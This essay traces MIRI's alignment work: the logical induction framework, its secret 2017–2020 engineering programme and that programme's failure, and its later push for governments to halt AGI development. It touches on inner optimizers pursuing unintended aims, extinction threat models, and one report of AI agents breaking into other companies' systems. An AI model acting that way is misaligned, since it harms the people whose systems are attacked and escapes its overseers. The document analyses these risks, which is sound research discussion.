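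Mathematicians have similar beliefs about harder questions. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, and Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs lie within some fixed distance of each other. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Logical Induction* that Zhang's proof had tempted them to believe the conjecture more strongly, which raises the question of how much more.

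A reasoner can't answer this using the ordinary rules of probability. Under those rules, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so even "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A reasoner who obeys the rules must then be at least as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2, and can never answer "one in ten". The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this problem by 1950. Ian Hacking and others later proposed applying the rule only after someone has proved that A implies B. That allows an answer of one in ten, but also nine in ten.

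Researchers also weren't sure what a good answer would look like. They had mostly drawn up lists of properties that a good reasoner should have, and Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen of these properties. In 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski had proved that no computable method could even approximate beliefs that combined a few of the most natural ones.

MIRI's researchers wanted a reasoner to notice both patterns in what is provable, such as that a program can't output both 3 and 4 on the same run, and statistical patterns, such as the apparent randomness of π's digits. When MIRI announced logical induction, it explained that each goal was fairly easy to achieve alone, but the simple methods for the two seemed incompatible. Garrabrant arrived at logical induction by trying to achieve both.

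### Prices, traders and exploitation

His solution treats probabilities as prices in a market. A slow process publishes a few more theorems each day. By day n, for instance, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Meanwhile, the reasoner posts a price for every mathematical sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.30 expresses a probability of 30%.

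The traders are computer programs. Each day a trader produces a rule that sets how many shares of each sentence it will buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. Only efficiently computable traders matter, meaning those whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. This limit allows them more computing time each day, but not enough to work out everything.

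To measure a trader's success, Garrabrant and colleagues considered every "world", meaning every way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent, by simple logic, with the theorems published so far. In world W, the trader's net worth after n days is

$$\sum_{i \le n} \sum_{\phi} T_i[\phi]\,\bigl(W(\phi) - P_i(\phi)\bigr)$$

Here T_i[φ] is the number of shares in sentence φ that the trader buys on day i, with sales counted as negative. P_i(φ) is that day's price, and W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in that world and 0 if it isn't. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all worlds still possible on each day, are bounded below but not above. Such a trader risks a limited amount, while its possible winnings grow without limit.

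Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader might lose everything it has spent. Afterwards every share is worth $1, and the trader gains another 50 cents every day. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose "φ or ψ" has a proof but neither φ nor ψ can have one. Ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30 cost $5 together. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, they are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

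A market meets the **logical induction criterion** if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and a reasoner whose prices meet the criterion is called a logical inductor. The criterion weakens an old test of rationality, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used to justify the ordinary rules of probability. In their version, a rational person never accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose money. That test is too strict for someone who doesn't know all of mathematics, since a bookmaker who knows one more theorem can always win. The weaker test limits the bookmaker's computing power and allows the reasoner a limited loss.

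It isn't obvious that any prices can meet the criterion. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy it; otherwise it is false and they should sell. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required every trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

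With that requirement, they could construct a logical inductor:

1. List all the efficiently computable traders, and run each with a budget of $1, of $2, and so on, scaling back its trades whenever it might overspend.
2. Combine them into one giant "trading firm", in which trader number k with budget b has weight 2 to the power −(k+b).
3. Each day, search for prices at which the firm's trades that day would gain it at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world.

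Over all days the firm gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If any trader on the list could win an unlimited amount at limited risk, the firm would too, because it always holds a fixed fraction of that trader's position and the budgets cap its losses from the other traders at $2. Since the firm's gains are limited to $1, no trader on the list exploits the market.

### Betting on the digits of π

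Consider a long series of claims that some very distant digit of π is a 7, each about a digit much further out than the last. Suppose a tenth of the claims are true, and no efficient method can pick out which. If the reasoner keeps pricing them at 0.30, a trader can sell a share of each. It receives 30 cents every time and pays out $1 a tenth of the time:

$$0.30 - 0.10 \times 1 = 0.20 \text{ per share}$$

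Over 1,000 settled bets, it takes in about $300, pays out about $100 and keeps about $200. If the price were 0.05, a buyer would gain 5 cents a share on average. Only at 0.10 is there no average profit in buying or selling, so the prices have to move toward 0.10.

This simple version leaves out some of what makes the proof difficult. The criterion rules out only unlimited winnings, so the reasoner could lose $200 to the trader and still be a logical inductor, as long as it eventually corrected its prices. The trader also has to wait for its bets to settle. The digits take longer and longer to compute, so a trader that sold a share every day would pile up unsettled bets. In some world consistent with the published theorems, all of those digits are 7s, so a trader with 1,000 open sales at 0.30 could lose $700, and the possible loss would keep growing. The trader in the actual proof never has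 more than one share's worth of bets open. It may trade very rarely, but it has no deadline. The continuity requirement also forces it to taper off its orders gradually as the price approaches 0.10.

The assumption about π is that the claims are true a tenth of the time, both overall and within every subset that an efficient trader could single out using the price history. If 7s were more common at every second position, a trader could bet on that, and the prices would have to follow the pattern. Nobody has proved this assumption. As Yuan noted, mathematicians haven't even proved that π's digits are "normal" in base ten, which would mean, among other things, that each digit turns up a tenth of the time. The price of 0.10 is also temporary, since the price of a claim about a particular digit goes to 0 or 1 once that digit has been computed.

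The same kind of argument gives many other results. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their method to have two of the seventeen properties, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more followed. In one of their examples, a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on a given input would prove the claim for that input. A logical inductor eventually gives each such claim a probability near 1 almost as soon as the claim can be written down, long before the run would finish. It has in effect learned that claims of this sort keep turning out true. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, also highlights the result that logical inductors place strong trust in their own reasoning. That result bears on the problem of trusting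 a successor, where formal proof had led to inconsistency.

### The limits of the result

Nobody can use the algorithm in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues called its running time "abysmal" and wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". Each day it must simulate a growing number of traders and then search through possible sets of prices until it finds one that works. An engineer also can't direct it to work on a particular question, such as whether a given program is safe.

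A second problem is that the criterion gives no useful guarantee of when the prices become good, and faster computers wouldn't fix this. Someone could set every price in a logical inductor to zero on day 23 and it would still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days never gives a trader unlimited winnings.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that there can be no general guarantee of how soon a provable sentence's price will approach 1. Suppose a program could calculate, for any provable sentence, a time by which its price would have risen above any chosen level below 1. Someone could then take any sentence, search for a proof, and meanwhile check its price at the calculated times for levels closer and closer to 1. Either the search would eventually find a proof, or the price would eventually fail a check, because the price of an unprovable sentence always settles below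 1. This procedure would decide whether any sentence of arithmetic has a proof, which no program can do.

In the discussion under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield raised a different complaint, that he expected logical induction to help little in understanding what gives mathematicians reasoned beliefs about conjectures. He thought this was among the most interesting parts of the subject. Mathematicians often believe a conjecture because of an analogy. They came to believe the Poincaré conjecture, for example, after William Thurston fitted it into a broader conjecture and found independent evidence for the broader one.

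Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that if mathematicians have some efficient procedure for making good guesses, then some trader uses it, and the prices must eventually become at least as accurate as those guesses. This is a strong guarantee, but it doesn't identify the procedure. Yuan thought that cognitive science was probably the right field for studying how people actually use analogy, and that the paper concerned how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to think.

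### How to recognise a deconfusion result

Logical induction excited Soares because a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could write down a theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle, and now they could. He thought it gave "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, and he expected real AI systems might reason about mathematics in a similar way. But he didn't consider the question fully answered.

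A rough test of deconfusion is whether people can now state something they couldn't state before. But Soares also thought such statements usually sound obvious once someone has made them, so a reader who sees only the finished statement can't easily tell a real advance from a restatement of what everyone knew.

Logical induction does better than that, because other people had already tried to solve the problem and left a record of where they got stuck. One short criterion then implied a dozen properties they had wanted separately. The idea also passed easily from person to person, as Soares said deconfusion should. A reader, Oscar Cunningham, explained the algorithm in three paragraphs in a comment on Yuan's post. Aaronson (2016), in *Stuff That's Happened*, recommended the paper to mathematicians, computer scientists and economists, and mentioned that readers of his blog had repeatedly asked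 the question it addressed.

In the comments on Aaronson's post, Matt Leifer disagreed that there had been a confusion to remove and called the puzzle a "pseudo problem". He read the old test as requiring people to avoid only bets that they *believe* are certain to lose. A mathematician who doesn't know whether a claim is provable can therefore bet on it either way without being irrational. Leifer accepted that this weakens the mathematics of probability. On this reading, the chance of "A or B" equals the sum of the separate chances only for someone who believes that A and B can't both be true.

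Leifer's reading dissolves the paradox and is simpler than 130 pages of mathematics. But it allows a person to price bets on every distant digit of π at 0.30 forever, which is not good reasoning. Garrabrant's criterion rules that out, and it also requires a reasoner to learn over time which claims exclude each other. The paper therefore removed some confusion, though perhaps about how people with limited time should learn mathematics rather than about what makes a bet irrational.

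Successful deconfusion should also make the next problem easier. In 2016, MIRI hoped the framework would open up questions in decision theory and game theory that had long seemed intractable. A year later, there was little evidence that it had. MIRI rated its 2017 progress on logical uncertainty and embedded learning at 2 out of 5, down from 5 the year before. Decision theory stayed at 3, tolerance of human error rose from 1 to 2, and the specification of values fell back from 2 to 1. However, one year is a short time for a new idea in mathematics, and MIRI had expected a slower year on logical uncertainty. The same standard should apply to later theories, such as Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism.

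### From logical induction to a trained network

Even a complete theory of mathematical belief would leave most of the alignment problem unsolved, because the logical induction criterion constrains only what a reasoner believes. Two systems could use the same logical inductor to predict the results of their actions and still pursue opposite goals. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved nothing about the networks that gradient descent produces. No test of a network over a limited period could show whether it was a logical inductor, because any finite stretch of bad prices is compatible with the criterion.

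The algorithm resembles the systems that worried MIRI in that it searches for whatever performs well, as gradient descent does. It runs every efficient trader and lets the successful ones influence the prices, and nobody needs to know how any of them works. So a clear definition of good reasoning doesn't by itself produce a system whose parts people understand. MIRI listed "benign induction" among its central problems in subsystem alignment, the study of how to keep parts of a system from pursuing unintended goals.

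Garrabrant and colleagues hoped for a less direct benefit. They thought engineers could more easily build reliable systems if they could relate their practical shortcuts to an ideal method known to behave well. Their precedent was Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which weights computable hypotheses by simplicity, as AIXI does. No one can run it, but they noted that practical machine learning often uses the same basic idea of consulting many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones. The resemblance doesn't show that engineers got the idea from Solomonoff, or needed his theory to use it. Critics of MIRI have since emphasized the lack of a route from theory to practice.

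MIRI's announcement included the application closest to alignment. Suppose an AI system tries to learn what a person wants by watching her play chess, and she makes a move that loses the game. A standard model treats her as a perfect reasoner who knows everything that follows from the rules, so the system may conclude that she wanted to lose. A model based on logical induction could allow for the possibility that she hadn't worked out the consequences of her move. This would correct a mistake in how researchers model people. But the system would still have to work out how far ahead she could see, and a theory of what reasoners learn in the long run is of very little help in predicting what one player will overlook in the next five minutes.

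## The research programme of 2017 to 2020 and its failure

MIRI's theory of logical induction could not usefully be run on a computer. In 2017 MIRI began more practical research, in which its staff wrote software to test their ideas about alignment. This programme became its largest project. MIRI published almost none of the work, so most of what outsiders know comes from a few pages of general description and yearly reports to donors.

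MIRI first mentioned the work in its April 2017 strategy update, calling it preliminary and exploratory. It planned to keep the results private until at least late that year and then reconsider. Nate Soares described the research at more length in November 2018. The ideas came from him, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, Soares's co-author on the 2014 agenda, who had begun a forerunner of the work about three years earlier.

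### An alternative to gradient descent

The most ambitious goal was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that could replace gradient descent. Gradient descent requires little more than parameters and a loss function, so the same procedure can train one network to play Go and another to translate French. MIRI wanted a method that applied as broadly, and for some of the same reasons, but produced systems that people could understand and direct.

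The method didn't have to be as fast or as easy to use as ordinary machine learning. Soares wrote that MIRI's algorithms were not going to pick out cat pictures any time soon. He acknowledged that many attempts of this sort are "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed". He thought MIRI's had a chance but didn't explain what made them different.

MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that a person could recognise as such by reading the program. In the early decades of AI, programmers wrote symbols and rules by hand. People could follow the reasoning of these programs, but the programs coped badly with unforeseen situations. Neural networks cope much better but are nearly unreadable. MIRI hoped to avoid both weaknesses. It was also running experiments on particular alignment problems that it considered deeper than any yet put into a computer environment.

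Soares didn't name those problems, but he told recruits that the work might, for example, shed light on whether there is a "loophole-free" way to limit how much optimization happens inside an optimizer. Suppose a developer runs a program that searches for better software to control a power station. She would like to be sure that the search won't settle on software that is itself an optimizer with other aims, and a guaranteed limit on the optimization inside the program would help. But nobody can prove such a limit without first saying what counts as optimization and how to measure it, and Soares had said he was still confused about this.

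MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, and its researchers often thought about the code in terms of type theory. A type states what sort of thing a value is, such as a number or a list. Before a program runs, a checker rejects any part that combines values in ways the types forbid. MIRI (2019) also looked for programmers with experience of "dependent" types, which can express more detailed claims. For example, a function that joins two lists might have the type

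$$\mathrm{append} : \mathrm{List}(A, m) \to \mathrm{List}(A, n) \to \mathrm{List}(A, m+n)$$

The function takes a list of m items and a list of n items and returns a list of m + n items. If it passes the check, no input can make it return a list of the wrong length. Testing can't guarantee this, since tests cover only the inputs that someone tried. But the function could still return the right number of wrong items, because its type specifies only the length.

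Anyone who wants such a guarantee for alignment therefore has to state the desired property exactly. Soares promised recruits clear answers from the work, such as whether their code had passed the type checker or whether they had found a proof. These checks could show whether a program met its specification but not whether the specification was the right one, which was the harder problem if MIRI was right about how confused everyone was.

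### Work for engineers

Much of the work in agent foundations was deciding which questions to ask. New researchers had to work independently and share the existing staff's sense of which questions mattered, and few people could do both. MIRI had therefore planned to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 researchers and stay there.

Soares thought the new research made it clearer what to do next. MIRI could have a good programmer build something, use it to test an intuition, and revise its ideas. It hoped to hire ten people in 2018 and 2019, mostly software engineers. They had to be about as good as Google's stronger programmers, but they didn't need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience. The first hires included Jesse Liptrap, who had spent four years on Google's Knowledge Graph, and Nick Tarleton, who had been lead architect at a search startup. MIRI later drew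 most of its recruits from AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a four-and-a-half-day workshop that it ran eight times in 2019.

By late November 2018, MIRI had added only two researchers (MIRI 2018). A year later it had added eight, and a ninth was due to start in February 2020, which would bring the research team to 20. MIRI also kept hiring for agent foundations, but much more slowly and mostly from people it already knew.

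### Nondisclosure by default

By November 2018 MIRI had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

One reason was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, and the errors can build up unnoticed. Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number instead. If x is between 1.9 and 2.1, for example, then

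$$x^2 \in [1.9^2,\ 2.1^2] = [3.61,\ 4.41]$$

Interval arithmetic makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's results were like that, MIRI should share them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't classify pictures on its own, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If MIRI's results were more like probability theory, publishing them might bring AGI closer.

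Soares thought it was very hard to predict which ideas an insight would lead to. He acknowledged that the danger would be smaller if AGI was near, because other researchers would have little time to turn MIRI's ideas into new methods. But MIRI's staff disagreed too much about timelines for him to rely on this.

He also thought the worry was slowing research down before anyone published anything. He and other MIRI researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. At retreats where everyone had agreed to keep everything private, researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. Keeping work private also meant they didn't have to explain half-formed ideas to people who mostly had no use for them. But in April 2017, MIRI had written that the benefits of writing up results would often outweigh the time it took.

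Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get useful criticism from outside and raise money. Other researchers would no longer benefit from its insights as they arose, and keeping secrets would take work and cause social friction. He planned to work hard on recruitment, and he wasn't very worried about slowing other people's research. He thought MIRI would probably bear the remaining drawbacks "in full". Even so, he expected the policy to speed up MIRI's own work significantly.

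Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI throughout the programme, formed the impression that secrecy slows research down significantly, "contrary to some views at MIRI", because secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research. He wrote this in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) in August 2024, shortly after MIRI had closed its agent foundations team. He also found it hard to see how the secret work would have affected the world. People at MIRI had always assumed that something would happen if they came up with something good enough, but it was never clear to him what. Soares had suggested that MIRI might wait until it could explain its ideas simply, or share them earlier with a trustworthy AI project. Neither suggestion makes it much clearer how a theory would get into the systems that companies were building.

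Demski knew the institute from the inside, so his judgement is worth more than an outsider's guess. But he called his view an impression and gave no example of a mistake that an outside reader would have caught. Soares's evidence for the opposite view was no stronger. Researchers' reports that they think more freely in private show that secrecy removed an inhibition, but not that their ideas were better. The programme did go more slowly than MIRI expected, but nobody ran the same research in public for comparison.

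Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer who joined MIRI in 2018, wrote after about 16 months there that some of what he wanted to do didn't seem to work in secret, because he needed much more outside feedback. He mostly worked on the periphery of the secret projects and helped when one came close to something he knew about. He was happy with this arrangement and thought that MIRI had benefited too.

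The policy probably cost MIRI some money as well. MIRI raised $601,120 in its December 2019 fundraiser, against a goal of $1 million, according to its *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020). It had raised $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. Several donors said they disagreed with the policy or no longer had enough information to judge MIRI's work. MIRI also listed lower cryptocurrency prices, changes in US tax law and chance as possible causes, and didn't know how much each had mattered. One to four large donors usually had a strong effect on the total, and in 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000.

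### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In November 2018 Soares wrote of the programme that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and some of his colleagues hoped that it would eventually open a way to attack every basic alignment problem. MIRI had been more guarded when it asked donors for money in 2017, warning them that "experiment" means that most things tried don't work.

Spending rose quickly over these years. The figures below come from MIRI's fundraising posts and from MIRI (2024), and they cover the whole institute.

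| Year | MIRI's spending | State of the 2017 programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | Begins as private, exploratory work |
| 2018 | about $3.5 million | MIRI describes its aims and starts hiring widely |
| 2019 | about $6 million | Soares reports steady but disappointing progress |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Soares judges that it has largely failed |

MIRI spent about $19 million over the four years. It has not said how much of that went to the 2017 programme. The total also includes spending on agent foundations, recruitment workshops, administration, and moving staff out of Berkeley during the COVID-19 pandemic.

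In December 2019 Soares reported that progress had been slower than he expected but steady, and that he felt a little less confused every week. He and his colleagues would get stuck on a problem for hours, realise they had been thinking about it wrongly, and come away understanding it better. He gave the hypothetical example of noticing that three problems that had looked quite different could all be best tackled with order theory, the mathematics of relations such as "is at least as large as" and "is part of".

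He had expected exciting results sooner and was disappointed that so much time had gone into clearing up his own confusion and strengthening his frameworks. He still expected some "reasonably soon". MIRI planned to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021, on the view that more people would speed up the work. Soares's description gives some reason to doubt that view. If his own hours of being stuck were typical, the programme was short of clear ideas, as agent foundations had been, and more engineers could have helped with that only indirectly.

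In December 2020, MIRI (2020) published a statement by Soares that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. In its newsletter, MIRI described the decision more mildly, as scaling the work back after "less concrete progress than we expected".

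Some staff left MIRI because its work was moving away from what suited them. Of those who stayed, some tried to rescue the research and others turned to different experiments. MIRI did not say how many people were in each group. It had no new plan yet, and it considered housing several unrelated lines of research or committing to an entirely new approach.

Lack of money doesn't explain the decision. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, gave MIRI $4.38 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $903,000, and other donors gave about $1.1 million. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter because it wanted to wait until its plans were more solid.

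The pandemic doesn't explain it well either. Many of MIRI's researchers spent the year living and working together in small groups in the countryside, and they felt research was moving faster, with shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction. MIRI counted the move away from the 2017 programme as the biggest of those changes. Its leaders may simply have reached a conclusion they would otherwise have reached later.

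### Three possible causes

Soares said he was unsure whether the programme failed because MIRI carried out the research badly, because the domain was too difficult, or because the theory behind the project was wrong.

Whether the research could still succeed depends on which of these causes was responsible. If MIRI had hired the wrong people or built the wrong experiments, another group could take the same ideas and do better. If the domain was hard, the ideas might be right but need decades. If the theory was flawed, neither better management nor more time would have saved it. All three cases would have looked much the same from inside MIRI in 2020, with capable people working hard and getting less than they had hoped. The causes could also have acted together, since researchers working from a flawed theory would find the domain difficult and would probably choose poor experiments.

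MIRI stopped before it found out which cause was to blame for the slow progress. Soares reasoned that the field was working to a deadline, so a project that moved too slowly had to give way to others, whatever was slowing it down. This is a sensible way to decide what to work on next, but it makes the decision less informative to anyone else. The decision also depended partly on how much time Soares thought was left, so a researcher who expected AGI in 2070 could have seen the same progress and carried on.

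Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. MIRI kept supporting the research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, but its 2024 strategy update reports no breakthrough from it. This is only weak evidence that something besides poor execution was to blame, because a few people with less support were not a fair test of what a well-run programme could have done.

MIRI's later assessments have been brief and have not settled why the programme failed. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that the whole field, itself included, had made little of the progress needed to align smarter-than-human systems. At the end of that year it wrote that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", both at MIRI and elsewhere. One employee, speaking only for himself, has since said that a large research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, was the right bet even though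 it produced essentially nothing. Those dates only loosely match the 2017 programme, so he may have been thinking partly of the work that followed it.

### Building and understanding

The programme had two aims that could succeed or fail separately. MIRI wanted a practical foundation other than gradient descent for AI that people could align, and it wanted its researchers to become less confused. The researchers could, for example, have learned a great deal about optimization and concluded from it that they had no workable replacement for gradient descent.

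Soares's verdict in 2020 was about the first aim, since he described the failed project as an attempt to develop new and practically feasible foundations for alignable AI. In 2018, though, he had said that MIRI was generally excited about a result because of the deconfusion it brought, not the engineering it made possible. By that standard, a programme could be worthwhile without producing a usable system. His 2019 report describes something like this, with confusion falling every week while the exciting results failed to appear.

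The second aim also seems to have gone badly. The December 2020 update ends by expressing disappointment with MIRI's recent concrete progress toward "understanding how to align AGI-grade optimization", which covers understanding as well as software. Feeling less confused is also weak evidence of being less confused, especially in a small group whose members mostly discuss the work with one another.

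Outsiders can't settle the matter because they have almost nothing to examine. MIRI published logical induction with its proofs, but for the 2017 programme it has released neither the list of problems nor the designs that didn't work. The order theory example doesn't help, because order theory turns up all over mathematics and computer science. Finding it in three problems could be a real discovery or could mean very little, and nobody can tell which without knowing the problems.

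Soares found a solution to the original tiling agents problem while working mainly on the new research. The solution might have given outsiders something to check, and in November 2018 he promised a paper on it "soon. Or, at least, eventually". MIRI's reviews of its main publications for 2019 and 2020 don't mention it.

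## MIRI's turn to policy and its view that the argument still holds

MIRI's leaders had no new plan when they gave up on the 2017 programme. They spent the next two years looking for one and began to explain publicly why the outlook seemed so bad to them. By 2023 they had concluded that governments had a better chance of delaying AGI than researchers had of understanding it in time. They never withdrew the 2018 argument for deconfusion, but now offer it as a reason to stop building AGI.

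### Public warnings, 2021 to 2023

According to its own history, MIRI published a series of dialogues with other alignment researchers and several essays on the dangers of AI in 2021 and 2022. In late 2021, when the first dialogues appeared, Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he couldn't see "a way out through hard work alone". He thought people could still hope that some part of his picture of the world was wrong, and prepare to take advantage if it was.

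On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post, usually known as "Death with Dignity", announcing that MIRI's new strategy was to die with dignity. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) describes the post as "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke. It opened by claiming that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard". Later that year, in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky explained at length why he expected AGI to kill everyone. The forecast in the April post was serious, as MIRI has soberly repeated it ever since, but MIRI did not resign itself to that outcome.

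MIRI later said it had tried to convey in these writings that the situation was dire, mainly because people understood far too little about how to align smarter-than-human systems. It thought most of the field worked on questions unrelated to the central difficulties, or made assumptions under which those difficulties disappeared. MIRI was repeating the necessity claim, but was now much more pessimistic about how far researchers still had to go.

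Even so, until about 2023 MIRI had more hope in a technical solution than in a political one, because getting countries to agree on a ban and enforce it seemed obviously difficult. Events that year made a technical solution look less likely and a political one more likely. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind ChatGPT, impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, and made it more plausible to them that developers could reach dangerous AGI with few or no new ideas. Meanwhile, the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected.

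The clearest sign of this was the response to an article Yudkowsky wrote for TIME magazine in March 2023, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs and wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. According to MIRI, the article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. Later that year the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive around that time, took part in a US Senate forum on AI. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking everyone there for their probability of doom.

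All of this showed that people would listen, but it was much weaker evidence that governments would act. MIRI itself wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

### The January 2024 strategy and the end of the agent foundations team

In January 2024, Bourgon set out a new strategy for MIRI with three objectives. The first was an international agreement among major governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it away from malicious or careless users. The second was to explain the danger to a wide audience, largely in support of the first, and research came third.

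MIRI proposed that governments not ready to agree to a halt build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided they had to. This is easier to ask of a politician who is worried but unconvinced than a halt is.

Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment programmes and expanding the research team, although he expected policy and communications to take priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that MIRI would continue to support various technical programmes. In May, MIRI said more bluntly that policy, communications and research on technical governance now came before technical alignment research. It wrote that its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that it believed nothing less would be enough.

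The best-known part of the old research ended that June. MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but as AI advanced, they became increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, but decided against both. It praised the team for "stellar work" and for making a real attempt at one of the most important problems people face.

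How long did MIRI think was left? In autumn 2023 it had polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6. Most of them expected AGI in under ten years, and one said 52, which pulled the mean up a good deal. MIRI didn't report how many people answered. If ten did, for instance, the mean of the other nine would be

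$$\frac{10 \times 14.6 - 52}{9} \approx 10.4 \text{ years}$$

The median researcher thus expected AGI around 2032, sooner than MIRI's combined estimate had suggested in 2017. The poll is evidence of what MIRI's staff believed and therefore of why they changed course, but it is weak evidence of when AGI will come, because the respondents had chosen to work at an organisation that worried about its arrival.

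Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote to Bourgon's announcement. She accepted that MIRI could usefully push for regulation in the short term, but thought that over a longer period research was what it did best. She wanted MIRI to hire more people for empirical work and to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that could support safety standards. For example, regulators didn't know how to write rules based on measurements of AI systems, and she thought working this out should be a priority for at least a year or two.

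Thiergart also doubted MIRI's choice of audience. She thought the debate lacked technical arguments, preferably backed by experiments, that could persuade government scientists and decision makers at AI companies. She expected persuading these people to achieve more over the next one to three years than regulation would. Events have partly supported her view, since by late 2026 many people inside the companies were calling for slower progress and the US government still opposed binding rules. But they spoke up after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, so their change of mind doesn't show that the research she wanted would have persuaded them sooner.

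### From the necessity claim to a halt

The strongest version of the leaders' case runs as follows.

1. Nobody can reliably align smarter-than-human AI without understanding it far better than anyone does today.
2. If developers build such a system anyway, it will probably cause human extinction.
3. At the present rate, developers will build one before researchers have the understanding.
4. Researchers can't speed up their work enough to change this, but governments could stop the developers.
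5. Governments should therefore halt development until researchers have the understanding.

The first premise is the necessity claim, more or less as Soares stated it in 2018. The third is the timing claim turned upside down. Write U for the date on which people understand enough to align AGI and A for the date on which somebody builds it. A good outcome then requires

$$U < A$$

In 2018 MIRI was trying to speed up the understanding needed to build advanced AI safely, and since 2023 it has tried to delay advanced AI itself. Both strategies assume that the understanding must come first, so MIRI's leaders can call their own research a failure without giving up the argument that led them to do it. Slow progress on deconfusion delays that understanding, which makes the situation more dangerous if deconfusion is necessary for safety.

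This position is coherent, and better than critics sometimes allow. MIRI's failure to develop its concepts in time doesn't show that they are unnecessary, but it doesn't support the claim that they are necessary either. Its researchers might have struggled just as much to find those concepts even if people could align AGI perfectly well without them.

Bourgon gave a rough idea of how large he thought the gap was. In his written statement to the Senate forum, Bourgon said that MIRI still hoped alignment was "solvable in principle". He thought a large research effort would eventually solve it, but that the effort might plausibly take more than one generation. Suppose that means two generations of 25 years each. Set against the median of nine years in the staff poll, the shortfall is

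$$50 - 9 = 41 \text{ years}$$

Neither number is very reliable, but the gap between them is so large that a pause of six months or even five years would make no real difference. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI accordingly wrote of holding back frontier AI "for a very long time".

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, that nobody will solve alignment in time, and MIRI's staff have said so. In the discussion under the January 2024 update, one reader worried that MIRI was staking its reputation on the difficulty of alignment. The reader feared that if alignment research appeared to make progress in the next few years, whether or not the progress was real, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. A MIRI employee replied that the organisation used other arguments too, but wanted to rely on this one because it was true and because its own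 views depended on it. Without that premise, the employee would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

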